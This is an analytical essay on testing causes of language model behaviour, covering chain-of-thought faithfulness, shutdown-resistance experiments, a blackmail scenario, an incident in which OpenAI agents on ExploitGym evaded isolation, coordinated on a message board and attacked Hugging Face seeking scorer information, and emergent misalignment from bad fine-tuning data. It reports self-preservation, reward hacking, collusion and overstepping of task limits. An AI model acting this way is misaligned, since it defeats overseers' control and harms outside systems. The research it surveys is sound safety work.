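Experiments on a model's internals can test whether it uses the same concepts when it writes out its reasoning as when it answers directly. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions on which both gave the same answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active just before the answer in each case. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

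Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost none. On one logic task, removing the shared features in Qwen3-8B produced 96 percent of the effect of removing every active feature. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had a 54 percent chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Some of the important shared features corresponded to nothing in the written text.

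The researchers interpret a large effect as evidence of faithful reasoning. Such an effect shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model has reasoned in writing, but not that the writing causes the answer, because the direct run contains no writing. A model that always settles on its answer first and then writes a matching argument could score well too. The researchers also left out questions on which reasoning changed the answer, where the text is most likely to matter.

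### Does the influence fade along the text?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether later steps matter less than earlier ones. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the correct answer's lead in logits over its strongest rival:

loss = 100 × (lead with correct text − lead with corrupted text) / |lead with correct text|

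If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75 percent. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50 percent. The table gives the average loss on two tasks and the step at which corruption did the most damage:

| Model | Loss, logic | Peak step, logic (of 16) | Loss, arithmetic | Peak step, arithmetic (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 16 | 96.7% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3% | 16 | 96.1% | 5 |
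| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5% | 11 | 61.5% | 6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that there is a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 percent of the way through the text, after which further steps contribute little or do harm. Their figures support this only in part. Including a third task, on matching brackets, only three of the nine combinations of model and task have a peak in that range. In two of the others, the last step mattered most, so no later decline could be observed.

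The deletions also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers point out that an error in a late step may do little damage because the earlier steps were enough to determine the answer. The late step would then be redundant in this test, but that would not show that the model ignores it in an ordinary run.

On the logic task, Gemma answered 99 percent of the questions correctly but became more confident when its reasoning contained an error. The resulting loss of −52.5 percent means the reasoning affects the answer, in the opposite direction from the one its content would suggest. Ye and colleagues describe this as a causal disconnection between the reasoning and the answer, but if the reasoning had no influence, the loss would be close to zero.

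### Reasoning without words

Some models carry out intermediate steps without writing them down. Coconut, for example, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. CODI trains a model so that its internal states match, at certain points, those of another model that reasons in writing. This latent reasoning leaves no text to read or edit, so tests of its causal chain have to intervene on the internal states.

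In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to three base models of up to 4 billion parameters, giving each model six latent steps. They set one step at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On arithmetic problems, several models changed 10 to 20 percent or more of their answers. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10 percent. Middle steps often mattered most, and the stronger base models were less sensitive. As with other ablations, a low figure could also reflect redundancy.

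Li and colleagues measured the links between steps by altering one step and checking how much this changed the model's prediction of the correct answer at each later step. When models reasoned in writing, each step mainly influenced the next, so the graph looked like a simple chain. In latent reasoning, the strongest influence often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last.

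The contrast may be partly due to the method. For written reasoning, the researchers represented each step by the last layer's output at its final token. Later positions in an ordinary transformer do not receive that output directly, so changing it can affect them only through the next word the model writes. In Coconut, the same kind of state becomes an input available to all later steps. The skipped steps are still a reason not to assume that latent reasoning is ordinary reasoning without the words, in which the third step must depend on the second.

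## Causes in the prompt, the setting and the training data

The internal states and written reasoning in a causal chain have their own causes in the prompt, the setting (the software, scoring rules and other agents that a model deals with) and the training data. These causes can conflict. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example "Redefine pi as 500", followed by a question about the first digit of pi. The prompt supports the answer 5, while what the model learned in training supports 3.

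To test a cause in the prompt or the setting, researchers change it and run the model again. A model's output varies from run to run, so they compare frequencies:

effect = P(behaviour | changed situation) − P(behaviour | original situation)

Changing a prompt and observing the effect on a model's behaviour requires no access to its internals. But it is hard to say what the change consisted of, because a new sentence can alter the model's instructions, its information and its estimate of whether it is being tested.

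### Models that resisted shutdown

A 2025 dispute shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on a few words. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, described giving models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

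Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished.

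Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the objection in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar environment, in which asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
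| The prompt also says that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs.

The DeepMind team counted a run as a failure if Gemini did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, including saving results or looking through files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7 percent therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs.

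The third version also changed two things. It settled which order took priority, and it told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may come from the second change. The last version is clearer evidence, because it left the original instructions alone and removed the conflict by moving the shutdown.

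### Self-preservation or ambiguous orders

These results show that most or all of the resistance in this environment required the conflict between the task and the shutdown, but there may have been other causes too. A weak preference for staying on might affect a model's behaviour only when its instructions were ambiguous, which would produce the same results. The DeepMind team accept this and claim only that the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

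Gemini's written reasoning suggests a further cause. In 33 percent of the failures without a warning and 89 percent of those with one, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. But the number of such runs fell from about 300 to about 140 with the warning, because there were far fewer failures. The warning seems to have worked best on runs in which the reasoning did not raise this possibility.

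One commenter on Palisade's results proposed that reasoning models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring them, as in their training. He rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for letting the shutdown happen, and the models resisted less. Also telling the model that it would never run again made no appreciable difference. He had used two of the models he tested to adjust the prompt, so the results for those two are weaker evidence, but they fit the DeepMind results.

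Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the behaviour. A model that avoids shutdown because it could not otherwise finish its task is protecting itself as a means to an end. Some commenters regard this as exactly the reasoning that safety researchers have long feared, and think the clarified prompt merely outweighed it. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal that comes from the prompt and can be overridden by another sentence there is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task. Both sides predict the result in every row of the table. One commenter suggested that the two views could be separated by instilling the goal through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and leaving conflicting orders out of the prompt.

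Ambiguous orders may not explain what models do in other scenarios. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, an executive plans to wipe an AI assistant. Anthropic also tested a version in which the assistant had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, and most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario.

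A later Palisade study covered more models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of them could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It accepts that some leading models resist in some situations, but argues that the prediction that future models will do so with catastrophic results needs separate support.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

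Researchers can rerun a test scenario as often as they like, but many explanations concern something that happened once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code of practice required developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root causes before the EU had described how to do so.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the agents did this. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and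 about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's account of the causes runs roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which nobody had planned.
2. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another.
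3. They worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.
4. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.
5. Other agents joined because they expected the results to be useful to them or to the group.

The belief in the third step was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A false belief can still cause behaviour, and it would be easy to test whether this one did by telling agents in a rerun how the scoring works.

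To study motives, METR had an AI model label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
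| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In its own technical report, published the same month, OpenAI instead emphasised the agents' wish to cheat by finding solutions online. The labels support both accounts to some extent, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives. When the labelling model had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR considers the two motives hard to tell apart. But it also found that most of the messages before the attack concerned ways to fool the scorer, and that many agents were already sure their tasks had no solution. These findings support METR's emphasis independently of the motive labels.

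Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the attack. The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

METR calls its answers preliminary. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not have time to check the motive labels carefully, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

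Experiments with hints have shown that written reasoning has limits as evidence. An agent may write that it wants information about the scorer when seeing hundreds of others join influenced its decision more. Resampling the reasoning with and without the messages that showed others joining could test this. But METR had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

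### What one event cannot establish

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

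A gap this large is unlikely to be an accident, but it does not show what caused it. Agents also joined the board more often when they had been reasoning for longer, and hard tasks lead to longer reasoning. "Unsolved" is also not the same as "impossible". ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which is more than the share that no model has solved. A direct test would give the same model only solvable tasks, with the same time limits, and count how many agents start looking for other routes.

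Seven hundred agents joined the attack, but that number does not make up for the lack of a rerun, because the agents read one another's messages and so are not 700 independent observations. If one early message had been different, most of them might have done something else. The logs can show that a message came before an agent's decision, and often that the agent mentioned it, but not how likely the attack was, whether it would have happened without the message board, or which of OpenAI's three factors were necessary for it.

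Accidental changes can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Agents had used a message board in June. OpenAI erased it on July 6, and a new one had appeared by July 8, so a board could form without leftover messages. But OpenAI says that the research model had been in training while earlier boards existed, so it may have learned the habit during that training.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is good evidence that the setting matters, but it doesn't show whether the prompt or the software caused the drop, because both changed together. The test also measures a general tendency, not the causes of the July attack.

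OpenAI looked for the origins of that tendency in training. It found cases where models had earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or getting around restrictions, and the rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs behind the research model. These rewards are a plausible cause, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. But the model's general ability would also have grown over the same period. OpenAI would have to repeat the training without those rewards to separate their effect from that of greater ability.

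METR's investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes.

### Removing data and retraining

The effect of a training example has a simple definition. Let θ stand for the model's weights after ordinary training, θ₋z for its weights after training without the example z, and f for the output to explain, such as the logit for "Austin". Then

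effect of removing z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Jin and Harrasse's team changed the training data on a larger scale. They trained four GPT-2 models on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent of the data. All four models divided text into tokens in the same way, so tokenization could not explain differences between them. The team then measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. In all four models, features in the middle layers responded more evenly than those near the input or the output. A model can therefore develop features shared between languages even when English does not dominate its training data.

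Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example. Training looks for weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. Removing z leaves the other examples slightly out of balance, and the weights move to a new minimum nearby:

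θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the output gives the estimate:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best value is their average, 3. At z = 6, the gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 and H is 1, so the estimated change from removing the 6 is −3/3 = −1. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be only 0.1 percent.

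### How well the estimates match retraining

Neural networks break the assumptions behind this formula. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and there are many minima, so training twice on the same data in a different order gives different weights. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) found that the estimates often poorly match the results of retraining. They more closely match what happens when the weights have to stay near their original values.

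Grosse and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. One case they studied was an AI assistant's statement that it did not want its developers to shut it down. For the largest model, many of the most influential passages came from science fiction about AI systems, often ones that wanted to survive. For the shutdown dispute, this suggests that a model might pick up such statements from stories. But Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the model without the stories, so the link remains an estimate.

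Researchers usually test these methods by training a model on each of many random subsets of the data and comparing the models' outputs with the predicted ones. They don't remove examples one at a time because the effect of one example is often smaller than the random variation between training runs. *TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) uses a rank correlation for the comparison. Suppose a method predicts changes of −1, 0 and 2 logits for three subsets, and retraining gives −3, 0.1 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the order is right, even though the sizes are wrong.

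Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that the estimates of earlier methods often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining large models, while those of their own method match almost perfectly. Their method fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then calculates how a small change in the weight given to each example would affect the final output through every step of training. It therefore works even if training hasn't reached a minimum. The drawbacks are that the calculation has to go back through the whole training run for each output, and that the answer applies only to that run. The same example might matter more or less with another random start.

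*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the ordinary estimates performed poorly in most of its tests on fine-tuned language models. One reason it gives is that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. STRIDE, which Jin and Harrasse list among their team's work, instead infers the important examples from the effects of changing subsets of the data. If only a few examples matter for an output, researchers can in principle find them with far fewer tests than there are examples.

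The formula also assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own attempts and learns from those that earn a reward. Removing one early reward would change the model's later attempts, which are part of its training data. Researchers therefore can't apply the formula directly to the rewarded cheating that OpenAI found.

### From bad advice to a "persona" feature

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with different data to test a causal chain that starts there. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20 percent of the time on a selected set. A model fine-tuned on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class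 did not develop this broad misbehaviour. The misbehaviour therefore depended on the context in which the model wrote the code as well as on the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the step between the training data and the model's behaviour. They found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance could have the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, while correct advice did not. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning, and picked out those whose activation had increased most. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to text by or about morally questionable characters.

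Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misbehaviour without any bad training data. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. The evidence for each part of the chain is therefore:

| Claim | Evidence | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data causes broad misbehaviour | Fine-tuning on incorrect or correct advice | Yes |
| Bad data makes the feature more active | Activations after each kind of fine-tuning | Yes, on the data |
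| The feature causes misbehaviour | Strengthening and suppressing it | Yes |
| The feature comes from characters in the original training text | Texts that activate it | No |
| The effect of the bad data passes mainly through the feature | Suppressing it after fine-tuning | Only in part |

The fourth claim is plausible, but nobody retrained GPT-4o without those texts. Suppression is an imperfect test of the last claim because it can push a feature below its original level and so counteract misbehaviour that arose in another way. A better test would reset the feature, on each prompt, to the value it had before fine-tuning and leave all the other changes in place. Any remaining misbehaviour would not have come through that feature, and the researchers did find other features that affected misbehaviour.

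They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. This is a useful repair but weak evidence about the cause, since new training can counteract a tendency wherever it came from. The same applies to OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident. If different training stops agents from attacking other systems, that alone will not confirm that the rewards for cheating led to the attacks.
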